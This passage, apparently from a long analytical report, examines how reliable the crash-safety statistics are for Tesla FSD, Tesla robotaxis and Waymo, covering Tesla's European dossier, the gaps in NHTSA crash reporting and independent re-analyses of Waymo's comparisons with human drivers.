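Tesla says that the "most direct and statistically valid comparison" is between its own cars with and without FSD, and that the US average merely supports the same conclusion. This is a good reply to much of the criticism, because Tesla uses the same crash definition and reporting system for both groups. Differences in tow-away reporting and the 12-year-old cars in the US average therefore don't affect the comparison.

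The European dossier goes further and divides North American crashes among four classes of road. The table gives its results for major collisions from January to October 2025. The manual group consists of Teslas with active safety features, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals.

| Road | FSD collisions | FSD rate per million miles | Manual rate per million miles | Reduction with FSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
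| Highway | 142 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% (34–54%) |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 29 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% (55–78%) |
| Urban collector (busier local roads) | 162 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% (41–57%) |
| Local access | 49 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% (21–55%) |

Minor collisions, in which the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h in a fraction of a second but no airbag deploys, fell by 48% to 59%. Chance can't plausibly explain these differences. The results are far better evidence than mileage totals or owners' stories, because readers can repeat the arithmetic using the crash counts, miles and definitions that Tesla gives.

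Tesla's description of the results is much more careful than "10 times safer". It calls them "observational associations" instead of proof that FSD caused the reduction, because the comparison doesn't control for weather, traffic or time of day.

Weather alone probably couldn't account for the whole difference. If bad weather made highway driving four times as dangerous and FSD drove 5% of its highway miles in it, manual drivers would have to drive 36% of theirs in bad weather to explain the gap.

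Several smaller biases could together erase the highway result. If the manual group had older cars, riskier drivers and harder conditions, and each of these raised its crash rate by 22%, the combined factor of about 1.8 (1.22 × 1.22 × 1.22) would be enough. On arterial roads, the same biases would still leave FSD with about 43% fewer major collisions.

Supervised FSD therefore seems more likely than not to have a lower crash rate than manual driving in comparable Teslas, at least on some roads. The size of the benefit is much less certain.

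Koopman wrote in November 2025 that a fair comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous, and that Tesla's report supported no useful conclusion. His assessment was reasonable for that report. The dossier addresses his complaint about vague road definitions, but not his concerns about who uses FSD, when they use it and which crashes are missing.

### What an auditor would ask

An auditor with access to Tesla's records could start with oddities that are visible in the dossier.

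**Why do the miles drop in every fourth quarter?** The drop is harmless, because the crash study covers only January to October of each year, so each "fourth quarter" is October alone. In 2025, manual highway mileage fell from 3.6 billion in the third quarter to 1.2 billion in the fourth, and FSD's fell from 444 million to 172 million. Tesla says it froze the data in October 2025 for checking and used the same months of 2024 to keep the seasons comparable.

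In October 2025, manually driven Teslas with active safety features had 340 major collisions on highways, compared with about 236 expected at the previous quarter's rate. October 2024 had no similar rise. Over the whole ten months, the daily count also varied much more than chance would explain, but only on highways. Pile-ups in bad weather might be responsible, or Tesla might have recorded some crashes twice. Removing October's excess would reduce FSD's highway advantage only from 45% to 42%, but a recording error could affect other months too.

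FSD also had a bad October on local access roads, with 15 major collisions, compared with 34 in the previous nine months. Its rate was 1.16 per million miles, above the manual group's 1.03. At FSD's earlier rate, the chance of 15 or more was about 1 in 400. But a result like that may appear by luck among 32 combinations of road and quarter, so it justifies examining the 15 collisions, not concluding that FSD had become worse.

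Some of FSD's advantage could come from newer cars, or from the people who buy them. The FSD group includes only cars with Hardware 4, Tesla's newer computer and cameras, while the manual group seems to include nearly every Tesla with active safety features. Those cars drove 25 billion miles in ten months, or 30 billion a year, which is about what Tesla says its whole manually driven US fleet covers.

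Tesla could easily fix this by limiting the crash study to Hardware 4 cars whose owners had turned on the FSD setting, as it did in a separate study comparing lane changes under FSD and manual driving. Ideally, the crash study would also compare each owner's driving with and without FSD.

**Why are the lane-change results so good?** In that study, FSD had 8 minor collisions in 163 million highway lane changes, while manual drivers had 528 in 106 million. That is a 99% reduction, about twice the reduction in minor collisions of all kinds. The manual drivers had another 1,158 in lane changes on other roads, for a total of 1,686 in 52 days. That is about a quarter of all the minor collisions the entire manual group would normally have had in that time, even though the study covered only some of its cars.

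Tesla's definition of a lane change may be responsible, because it counts any crossing of a lane marking with the turn signal on, which might include some turns at junctions. An auditor should also ask how Tesla counts a crash that happens after a driver takes over during FSD's lane change. Tesla describes a five-second rule for the main crash study but doesn't say whether it applies here. Without such a rule, the crash might count against the manual group.

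Tesla says in the dossier that FSD's crash rate fell while drivers were disengaging it less often, and cites Study 4 as evidence. But Study 4 is about tired drivers and contains no disengagement rates. It found that the cars' monitoring system detected a third as many signs of fatigue per mile with FSD on. The study used only 1.6 million of FSD's 1.2 billion highway miles, and Tesla doesn't explain how it chose them.

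Tesla says that it validated and audited the crash data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, over several months. They checked whether FSD or the driver had control, whether any crashes appeared twice, and whether the crashes matched the cars' own data. These checks are useful for crashes already in the database, but they can't find a crash whose report never arrived. To find missing crashes, an auditor would need to compare Tesla's list with police records, insurance claims and lawsuits.

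### Would the results carry over to Europe?

Tesla's crash rates for FSD come from North America, where manually driven Teslas crash more often than in Europe. On highways, European owners driving manually had 0.117 major collisions per million miles, almost the same as FSD's North American rate of 0.118. FSD's rate was 43% lower than the European manual rate on arterial roads, 16% lower on urban collectors, and not clearly different on local roads.

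In its summary, Tesla says that North American FSD beat European manual driving in every comparison. The detailed table shows that FSD did worse on highways, though by a negligible amount. More importantly, comparing FSD on American roads with people on European ones can't show how FSD would perform in Europe. It might reduce crashes by as much as it seems to in North America, or it might cope less well with unfamiliar signs and junctions.

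Tesla's only European crash record for FSD comes from its test drivers, who covered about 994,000 miles with no collisions "due to FSD performance". The company doesn't explain how it decided what was due to FSD. Even no collisions of any kind would be weak evidence, because European owners driving manually would, at their usual rates, have about 1.2 collisions over that distance, major and minor combined, and a 31% chance of having none.

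Near misses can indicate risk earlier than crashes do. On three of the four classes of European road, automatic emergency braking activated 70% to 97% less often with FSD than in customers' manually driven cars. On the fourth, local access roads, it activated slightly more often with FSD, 683 times per million miles compared with 654. Tesla discloses this and points out that the FSD figure comes from only 37 activations. Trained test drivers supervised the system, so ordinary owners might get different results.

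### How European authorities received the figures

Tesla submitted the dossier under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law. Article 39 lets a country approve technology that doesn't fit existing rules if the manufacturer shows that it is at least as safe as those rules require. A modest but well-supported result could be enough, because Tesla doesn't need to prove that FSD is 10 times safer, or even twice as safe.

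Tesla still used its bolder figures with regulators. In a November 2024 letter to RDW, it linked to its safety report and claimed that "increased usage" of FSD "leads to safer roads", according to Electrek. After RDW approved FSD in April 2026, a Tesla policy manager sent Swedish officials a presentation supporting approval there. The manager claimed in the slides that cars using FSD went more than seven times farther between crashes than the average American driver, and that FSD could save 32,000 lives and prevent 1.9 million injuries.

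Reuters' *Exclusive-Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) reported that independent researchers considered the statistics misleading marketing. The figure of 32,000 lives assumes that Teslas using FSD would replace every American vehicle, including lorries and motorcycles, and that each would be at least seven times safer than the vehicle it replaced. It also uses a ratio based on airbag crashes to estimate deaths, which Tesla's figures don't measure.

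Some coverage of the criticism was inaccurate too. Stan (2026) wrote in *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* that the seven-times claim assumed every American vehicle would be replaced, but that assumption belongs to the estimate of lives saved. IT之家's *为拿FSD欧洲许可，特斯拉被指提交了夸大的安全数据* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Reuters investigation, said Tesla's baseline included many light scrapes. The baseline is too broad, but it includes only crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing.

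RDW said that it didn't rely on marketing claims or outside statistics and had tested FSD itself on tracks and public roads. The Dutch transport minister also denied that the approval was based on Tesla's statistics, according to Ground News' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators*. Alvarez (2026), defending Tesla on the website EVwire, emphasised that RDW had spent more than 18 months on its own testing and concluded that FSD, used as intended, makes a positive contribution to road safety.

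This is a good answer to the charge that Tesla's marketing fooled the Dutch, but it doesn't validate the crash rates. RDW's own tests could show whether FSD handles particular situations, but only Tesla's fleet has driven enough miles to measure how often FSD has serious crashes.

RDW's public statements don't make clear whether it checked the fleet data. It said it had verified and audited all the data Tesla collected during testing, but according to IT之家 it didn't say whether this included the American crash statistics. Tesla's account of a joint audit suggests that it did. The two accounts could be consistent. But Popa (2026) reported in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that RDW sealed its safety review at Tesla's request, so outsiders can't see what RDW checked or found.

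Sweden's transport administration, Trafikverket, objected to a setting in FSD, which is much easier to check than a crash rate. The setting, Speed Offset, lets the driver choose how far the car may exceed the speed limit it detects. In June 2026 Trafikverket recommended that Sweden vote against EU-wide approval unless Tesla changed its position, according to Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026). B.T.'s *Svensk myndighed er skeptisk over for Teslas førersystem* (2026) identified Speed Offset as the reason.

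In its dossier, Tesla defends FSD's driving above the detected speed limit with 680 samples of it doing so on European roads. In 98% of them, the car was going no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic, which suggests that FSD usually keeps pace with other cars when it speeds. But Tesla selected only moments when FSD was already over the detected limit, so the samples don't show how often it speeds. They also don't show whether keeping pace with speeding traffic is safe.

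Other governments have been more favourable. Germany's transport minister supported rapid approval across the EU in October, according to *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla's driver-assistance software* (Stan, 2026). Prior (2026) reported that Italy in November became the 12th of 27 member states to accept the system, and that EU approval requires 15. Those 15 must also represent at least 65% of the EU's population, and a country that has approved the system nationally could still vote against it.

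The EU committee responsible had discussed the application at two earlier meetings without voting. *EU May Finally Vote on Tesla's Assisted-Driving System on December 15* (Faisal, 2026) reported that the next meeting had moved from 1 December to 7 December and then to 15 December, and that its draft agenda was the first to mention a possible vote. In early December the European Commission confirmed that Tesla must make safety-related changes before EU-wide approval (Jakobi, 2026, *Tesla Assisted Driving*). *Tesla FSD* (Matta, 2026) reported on 4 December that Musk still hoped for approval that month.

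## What do mandatory crash reports record, and what do they leave out?

Tesla chooses which crash rates to publish, but it must report individual crashes to the federal government. NHTSA's Standing General Order, first issued in 2021, requires the companies it names to report crashes involving driver assistance or driverless systems. It now names 106 companies, including comma.ai.

### Which crashes companies must report

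The order defines a crash as any physical impact with another road user or with property that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death. A car can be involved without touching anything, for example if its sudden braking contributes to a collision between two other cars. The order's 30-second attribution window also covers attempts to switch the system on, even if it did not engage.

Whether a company must then report a crash depends on the crash's outcome and the vehicle's level of automation. The order treats Levels 3 to 5 as one category, which includes test vehicles with a safety driver.

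| Outcome | Level 2 | Levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within five days | Within five days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Within five days |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | No report | Monthly |
| Only property damage, $1,000 or less | No report | Monthly, if the automated vehicle crashed alone or did the striking |
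| No physical impact | No report | No report |

The five-day reporting deadline runs from when the company hears about the crash, even if it hears through a customer's complaint, a lawsuit or a news story that it hasn't verified. Penalties for a related series of violations can reach about $139 million.

The order counts more events as crashes than most people would. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* describes a September 2026 report of a robotaxi in Dallas that drove over a pothole at about 29 mph. A passenger said they had sought medical care, so the federal data lists the event as a crash with a minor injury and a hospital visit.

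### What changed in 2025

An amendment that took effect on 16 June 2025 reduced paperwork by abolishing one-day reports for the worst crashes, adding the $1,000 threshold, and stopping most cases of two companies reporting the same crash. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published on 26 May, estimates that the industry now spends 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319. Tow-aways also no longer trigger reports for Level 2 systems, so counts from before and after June 2025 aren't directly comparable.

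Companies no longer have to file a monthly report when they have nothing to report. This saves time, but NHTSA could penalize a company if its empty report was false. Without those reports, an outsider can't tell a month without crashes from a month in which the company failed to report them.

### Four gaps in the data

The reports don't include mileage or fleet size, so they can't show a crash rate. They also depend on how well each company detects crashes. Some manufacturers receive crash data from their cars almost immediately, while others may hear about a crash only if the owner contacts them and mentions that driver assistance was on.

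If two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes, but one learns of 90 and the other learns of 10, the first will look nine times as dangerous. NHTSA warns about this problem, but the order does little to fix it, because a company that collects less data knows of fewer crashes to report. Comma.ai may find it especially hard to detect crashes, since it doesn't make the cars that openpilot steers.

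Tesla files about 85% of all driver-assistance crash reports, according to Electrek's *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*. That doesn't mean Tesla accounts for 85% of the danger, because its cars are unusually good at reporting crashes and Electrek believes its owners drive more assisted miles than any other carmaker's.

The third gap is that incidents without an impact don't have to be reported. A car can run a red light or pass a stopped school bus without triggering a report. In July 2026 the Department of Transportation told developers to stop their vehicles from obstructing emergency services, warning that a vehicle that "cannot safely interact with first responders is a danger to the general public", according to Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders*. But a robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without touching it or causing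 a crash doesn't have to appear in the federal data.

Companies can ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating within its intended conditions, and the narrative of what happened. Electrek found that Tesla withholds the narrative in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Without the software version, readers often can't tell whether a Tesla was using FSD or Autopilot.

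Some reports may also arrive late, which would make the most recent months look safer than they were. Hawkins reported in *Tesla is dragging its feet in reporting FSD and Autopilot crashes* that NHTSA was investigating whether Tesla had met its reporting duties. A long delay between a crash and its report doesn't prove a violation, because the company may have learned of the crash late.

### Matching sealed reports to fatal crashes

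Tesla's reports still show the city, month, time, model, road type and speed before the crash. In 2026 Electrek began using these details to identify fatal crashes that the local press had covered as ordinary accidents. It converts the reported time to local time, compares it with the time police gave, and checks that no other crash that month fits. It had confirmed nine cases by 15 October, and *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported another three in November.

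In two of the nine crashes, a Tesla driver died after another vehicle hit their stopped Model 3. One was in Lake Mary, Florida, where a lorry hit the car in a live motorway lane. The other was in Mesa, Arizona, on 31 October 2025, where a pickup hit another 2020 Model 3 on a motorway. Gizmodo noted that early news coverage of both crashes didn't mention driver assistance, but Tesla's filings listed it as engaged.

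The public data doesn't show why the cars stopped. The system might have braked for something that wasn't there, which would be a defect, or it might have stopped because the driver had become unresponsive, which could be a safety feature working as designed. Stopping in a live lane is dangerous either way. The reasons might have been in the narratives, but Popa reports that Tesla redacted them.

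Electrek's matching is convincing where the time, place, model and outcome all agree. It shows that driver assistance was involved in crashes without the public knowing, but not that the system caused them.

In Clute, Texas, a Model 3 left the road and its driver died. Police suggested a medical episode, while Tesla's report listed a speed of 104 mph with driver assistance engaged. Both accounts could be true, though Electrek argued that they "can't be the whole story". A driver who fell ill might have pressed the accelerator with the system still on, and Tesla's records could probably show whether that happened.

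In two other cases Electrek inferred that the system was FSD, because one car was turning left at an intersection and the other ran a stop sign. The inference is reasonable, but the software version would be better evidence.

### When more crashes don't mean more risk

Electrek was less careful with totals when Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, called July 2026 the worst month on record for Tesla driver-assistance crashes. Tesla had reported 236, up from 135 in March and 209 in June. Chance could easily explain the increase since June but not the increase since March, though more driving could explain that. If owners drove 75% more assisted miles in July than in March, the risk per mile didn't change.

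Four of the July crashes were fatal. FSD has recently been driving roughly 670 million miles a month. At the national rate, about 11 vehicles would be involved in fatal crashes over that distance, even without counting Autopilot's miles. Four is therefore not alarming in itself, but it doesn't prove safety, since the national average is a poor baseline for Teslas and Tesla may not know about every death.

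Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, made the better argument that crashes had grown faster than miles driven. From January to September 2026, Tesla reported 536 driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments on highways, up 160% from a year earlier, and 414 on other roads, up 186%.

Tesla's published totals allow a rough check. FSD miles grew by about 264 million a month between August 2024 and October 2025, and by about 670 million a month from then until May 2026, or 2.5 times as fast. Motorhead also notes that the share of miles driven off highways rose from 36% to 42%. If the crash rate on each kind of road had stayed the same, the expected number of airbag crashes would be:

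Highways: 206 × 2.5 × (58 / 64) = about 470

Other roads: 145 × 2.5 × (42 / 36) = about 420

The total of about 890 is 6% below the 950 that Tesla reported. The mileage estimate could easily be off by more than 6%, and it leaves out Autopilot, so the data don't clearly show whether FSD became safer or more dangerous. The argument also doesn't fully support the headline, because a system can get worse and still crash less often than people do.

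### Tesla's robotaxi crashes

By mid-January 2026, Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin had 14 reported crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Gioino (2026), in *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, calculated that this was four times the rate of minor collisions for human driving in Tesla's safety report (one per 229,000 miles) and more than eight times a crash rate attributed to NHTSA (one per 500,000 miles).

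At that point, nobody outside Tesla and NHTSA could check how serious the 14 crashes were, because Tesla had withheld every narrative. In May 2026 Tesla released all the narratives, by then 17, and Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* summarized them. In six of the first 14 crashes, another road user hit the Tesla, including a pedicab that clipped a mirror at a red light and a bus that sideswiped a stationary car. In another, the Tesla hit a dog, which ran away. In the other seven, the Tesla hit an object or a parked vehicle, three times at 4 mph or less.

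Judging by the summaries, perhaps four of the 14 crashes could count towards the 229,000-mile baseline: an 8 mph collision with a fence, a 6 mph collision with a metal chain, a car that reversed into the Tesla, and a rear-end collision after which the safety monitor sought medical care. Tesla requires a sudden 8 km/h (5 mph) change in speed, which a clipped mirror or a kerb touched at 2 mph doesn't cause.

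At the human rate, 800,000 miles would produce about 3.5 minor collisions, so four is about average. With so few collisions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from a third of the human rate to three times it.

The 500,000-mile baseline is a worse match because it is close to the national rate for police-reported crashes, rather than the rate for crashed vehicles, which is about one per 300,000 miles. Most of the 14 crashes would probably not have been reported to police.

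The mileage is uncertain too. Electrek's *Tesla Robotaxi had 3 more crashes, now 7 total* gives Tesla's total as 250,000 miles by early November 2025, while Gioino gives about 700,000 by the end of that month. If both totals counted the same driving, the fleet would have had to drive about 450,000 miles in a few weeks, then only about 100,000 in the next six weeks. They probably cover different kinds of driving.

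None of this shows that the robotaxis were safe. A safety monitor was on board in all 17 crashes and may have prevented more. An attentive driver should also be able to avoid chains and poles. In two of the 17 crashes, a remote operator had taken over and drove into a fence or a barricade, so the count for Tesla's automated system includes human mistakes. Electrek later reported a third such crash, in Houston.

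Headlines about Tesla's Cybercab had the same problem as the earlier robotaxi coverage. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) reported eight crashes in the first two months of service. According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, only four of them happened during driverless taxi service, all at about 5 mph or less. Both crashes with reported injuries happened during faster tests with a driver on board.

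Tesla has used vague categories in its own favour. In July 2026, its AI chief claimed "zero notable incidents" in more than 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The federal data has no "notable" category. Even if the word covered every police-reported crash, a fleet with an average crash rate would have a 29% chance of driving that far without one.

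In December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous robotaxi miles. Kothari pointed out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't say whether the total included supervised driving or testing before the service began. Dividing the federal crash count by 10 million could therefore compare crashes from one kind of driving with miles from another.

### An early warning or a scorecard

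In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA describes the order as "an early-warning mechanism" for finding defects, not a way of comparing companies. Fourteen public comments proposed changes, but the agency decided to keep the order as it was. It argued that collecting mileage would change the order's focus and add to the burden, and that it can request mileage once it opens an investigation. It rejected reports of near misses as too burdensome, and said that verifying reports first would delay information it needs while the evidence is fresh.

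The last argument is a good one, and verification can come later. The order has also given early warning of problems, as crash reports helped prompt the investigation into how FSD handles red lights. NHTSA also had sensible reasons to keep the 30-second window. A driver may need time to take over or may be confused about who is driving, and changing the window would make new reports harder to compare with old ones.

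The case against collecting mileage is weaker. NHTSA estimates that the reports take each company an average of about 180 hours a year. Adding a monthly mileage total would be little extra work for a company whose cars already send it data, although some carmakers may not know how far their customers drive with assistance on. NHTSA also needs mileage to use the reports as an early warning. When Tesla's reports rise from 135 to 236 a month, NHTSA cannot tell whether the increase is a warning unless it knows whether driving rose as much.

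Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal made a similar argument in a letter to NHTSA on 16 June 2026. According to Markey's office, they wanted companies to disclose mileage, fleet size, road type and operating conditions, as well as the data and methods behind any public safety claim. They also wanted reports of traffic violations, unplanned stops and interference with emergency vehicles.

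The senators asked five questions and wanted answers by 6 July. One was whether NHTSA had ever evaluated Tesla's claims that FSD is seven or ten times safer than human driving. Another was why the agency lets Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes. "All details" is an overstatement, since companies can withhold only three fields, and Electrek traced the fatal crashes using the others. But the senators were right that NHTSA doesn't have to accept every confidentiality claim, because its chief counsel decides whether each one is justified.

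NHTSA had already rejected the demands for data on mileage and near misses in its May notice, published three weeks before the letter, and had said that misleading marketing was outside the notice's scope. But NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which would give it another chance to consider these changes. The current order expires in April 2028 unless NHTSA extends it or issues a new rule. The Trump administration is also developing safety requirements for how autonomous vehicles behave on the road, according to Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026).

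### Reporting duties in Europe and Britain

UN Regulation 171, the international rule for driver assistance under which the Netherlands approved FSD, requires manufacturers to monitor their systems in use, notify the approval authority of safety-critical occurrences and report to it periodically. That can give the authority more complete information than a series of separate crash reports. But the regulation doesn't create a public database like NHTSA's, so outsiders can't check the authority's conclusions.

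Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers vehicles that the government has authorised as self-driving. The government must monitor their safety and publish its findings. Inspectors can investigate incidents without assigning blame, and companies commit an offence if they withhold safety information or give false information. These powers are stronger than a reporting order, but the Act's reporting duties don't cover Level 2 systems such as FSD and openpilot.

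### What an incident report should contain

Combining NHTSA's public records with regular monitoring and independent checks would make the incident reports more useful, though mileage data would still be needed separately.

| Item | NHTSA's order | A better report |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | Broader for Levels 3 to 5 than for Level 2 | The same list for both, with severity recorded on a common scale |
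| Attribution window | 30 seconds | 30 seconds, with the exact time between disengagement and impact |
| Narrative and software version | Companies may request confidentiality | Public, except for personal information |
| Events without a crash | None | Monthly counts of defined events |
| Completeness | NHTSA looks at police reports, news stories and complaints | Regular matching with police and insurance records |

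The order doesn't require a report when a car using FSD needs a tow but nobody goes to hospital and no airbag deploys. The same crash in a robotaxi does require one. Using the same reporting triggers for both would let readers compare them. Reports of severity should also include the change in speed, so readers can tell a scrape from a collision.

The reports don't give the exact number of seconds between disengagement and the crash. With that number, readers could apply Tesla's five-second window, NHTSA's 30-second window or any other window under 30 seconds to the same crashes.

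Tesla argued that publishing its crash narratives would harm it financially by letting competitors assess its progress. Other robotaxi companies publish theirs, and Tesla's narratives helped the company by showing that other road users caused many of its crashes. Companies write the narratives themselves, so a regulator should also check a sample against video and vehicle logs.

Mandatory crash reports leave out events that don't end in a crash. NHTSA is right that companies can't write a report on every near miss. At the FSD Community Tracker's recent rate of one critical disengagement per 1,950 miles, 670 million miles of driving in a month would produce about 340,000 critical disengagements. Companies could instead submit automatic counts of events such as hard braking, running a red light or blocking an emergency vehicle, and write full reports only on the most dangerous ones.

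A regulator could independently check a company's reporting by taking a random sample of serious crashes from police and insurance records, obtaining the cars' logs, and counting the crashes the company should have reported but didn't. If driver assistance had been on in 30 of the sampled crashes and three of those were missing from the federal data, the best estimate would be that 10% of such crashes go unreported, with a plausible range of about 2% to 27%.

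Motorhead's figures imply that federal reports include about 350 airbag crashes with Autopilot or FSD from January to September 2025. Tesla's European dossier counts 382 major collisions with FSD alone from January to October. Even with one month less, the federal count should be well above Tesla's, because it includes Autopilot and allows more time between the system's last use and the crash. Tesla's count may be higher because it also includes crashes in which safety devices other than airbags deployed, and covers all of North America. An auditor with both lists could match individual crashes to check whether any are missing from the federal reports.

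## What mileage data, comparison and audit would support a judgement?

Waymo publishes the mileage that federal crash reports leave out, so outsiders can calculate its crash rates. By June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo breaks that total down by area, with 92.1 million miles in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Its comparison with human drivers is the most complete that any robotaxi company has published, so it is the best one to test.

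### How Waymo compares its cars with human drivers

1. Waymo starts with the crashes it reports under NHTSA's order and publishes the report number of each. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, and those in which the car was in a legal parking space, because police databases don't count such vehicles either.
2. It sorts the crashes by severity. The federal reports show whether anyone was hurt and whether an airbag deployed. For serious injuries Waymo requests the police report, and counts the crash if an officer recorded an incapacitating injury or a death.
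3. It calculates the human rate from police records and traffic estimates for the same counties. It includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes.
4. It adjusts the human rate for where in each city its cars drive.
5. It raises the human injury rate to allow for crashes that nobody reported to the police.
6. It calculates 95% confidence intervals, treating crashes as rare, independent events.

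The adjustment for location uses a weighted average:

human benchmark = sum over all areas of (share of Waymo's miles in the area × human crash rate in the area)

Suppose human drivers have 6 injury crashes per million miles in a city's centre and 2 in its suburbs. If they drive 20% of their miles in the centre, their average is 2.8. If robotaxis drive 70% of their miles there, the fair benchmark is 4.8, the human rate for that mix of streets. A robotaxi fleet with a rate of 3 would look slightly worse than the city's average driver, even though humans driving the same mix would crash 60% more often than the fleet.

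The adjustment for unreported crashes relies on NHTSA's estimate that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. Dividing the police-reported human crash rate by 0.68 raises it by 47%. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%. Waymo does not adjust the rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries in this way.

The table gives the results to June 2026, with counts calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

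| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo | 286 | 13 | 95% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Chance can't explain these differences. If the benchmarks are right, their 95% confidence intervals are about 79% to 85% for injury crashes and 85% to 99% for serious ones. But these intervals account only for chance, so they would be just as narrow if the benchmarks were wrong.

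Intersections account for nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes. Waymo had 15 injury crashes there, and human drivers would have had 404. The difference is much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, where Waymo had 88 and human drivers would have had 169. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault.

### Papers, insurance claims and a checklist

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Jang summarises two of their papers. The first covered 7.1 million miles and found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported ones. The second covered 56.7 million miles, divided crashes into 11 types and found the largest reduction at intersections. Peer reviewers can judge whether a method makes sense, but they don't normally check a company's mileage.

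Jang's own method avoids that problem by comparing the mix of crash types instead of their rates, so it needs no mileage data. Its results are consistent with a large reduction in intersection crashes, but they can't show how often Waymo's cars crash.

Insurance claims are another check, because they don't depend on anybody calling the police. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of liability claims, in which someone seeks compensation from the other party's insurer. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer property-damage claims than for human drivers, and no injury claims. The second covered 25.3 million miles, and *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that it found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

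The second study also compared Waymo with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, and Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. This implies that the newer cars had about 14% fewer property-damage claims and 20% fewer injury claims than the average car. The age of the human-driven cars therefore explains very little of Waymo's advantage.

Washington (2026), in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*, reports that the insurance trade association NAMIC still wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims. That seems reasonable, since the larger Swiss Re study covers less than a tenth of Waymo's current mileage.

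Researchers have also published a checklist for such comparisons, called RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), which may become an international standard. It recommends reconciling the different rules for reporting human and automated crashes, and matching the two groups as closely as the data allow. It also recommends crashes per mile over the more familiar miles between crashes. The same increase in miles between crashes can mean different reductions in the crash rate. Going from 750,000 to 1 million miles between crashes cuts the rate by 25%, while going from 250,000 to 500,000 halves it.

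Waymo assessed its own compliance with the RAVE checklist, whose lead author also led the research on Waymo's human benchmarks. The checklist's advice still looks sound, but an outsider should assess compliance.

### What happened when outsiders redid the comparison

Teoh and colleagues at IIHS chose for themselves which crashes to count and which human baseline to use. They reduced 1,692 federal records to 977 separate incidents, then removed about a quarter, mainly incidents that happened off public roads, involved manual driving or weren't really crashes. All three researchers read the narratives to judge whether a reasonable person would have called the police, and they discussed any case on which no two of them agreed.

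Their method depends on judgement and on narratives the companies wrote. But it passed a simple test, since the federal records mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes they judged reportable and only 16% of those they didn't. Their overall result was a 68% reduction, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

The two comparisons differ most in San Francisco, where Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes and IIHS found 35% fewer police-reportable crashes. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain the gap. IIHS's figures give this some support, as injury crashes made up 53% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in San Francisco and 43% in Los Angeles, which has the same legal threshold for reporting damage. San Francisco's police may record fewer minor crashes, which would make its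 human drivers look safer than they are.

The human baselines differ too. Waymo's benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, over five times IIHS's figure of 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. IIHS also included the wider urban area and didn't adjust for where Waymo's cars drive. An auditor should examine Waymo's San Francisco benchmark closely, because Waymo's largest reduction in injury crashes is measured against it.

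A deliberately harsh test compares Waymo's own injury rates with IIHS's unadjusted human rates. The years don't match exactly, but Waymo's rate is still 47% lower in San Francisco, 50% lower in Los Angeles, 58% lower in Phoenix and 63% lower in Austin. The choice of baseline greatly changes the size of the benefit but doesn't seem to eliminate it.

### Zipper's case that the question is still open

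*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* appeared in January 2026, six months before the IIHS study. In it, David Zipper, a senior fellow at the MIT Mobility Initiative, argued that independent researchers remained unconvinced. He collected several objections, some much stronger than others.

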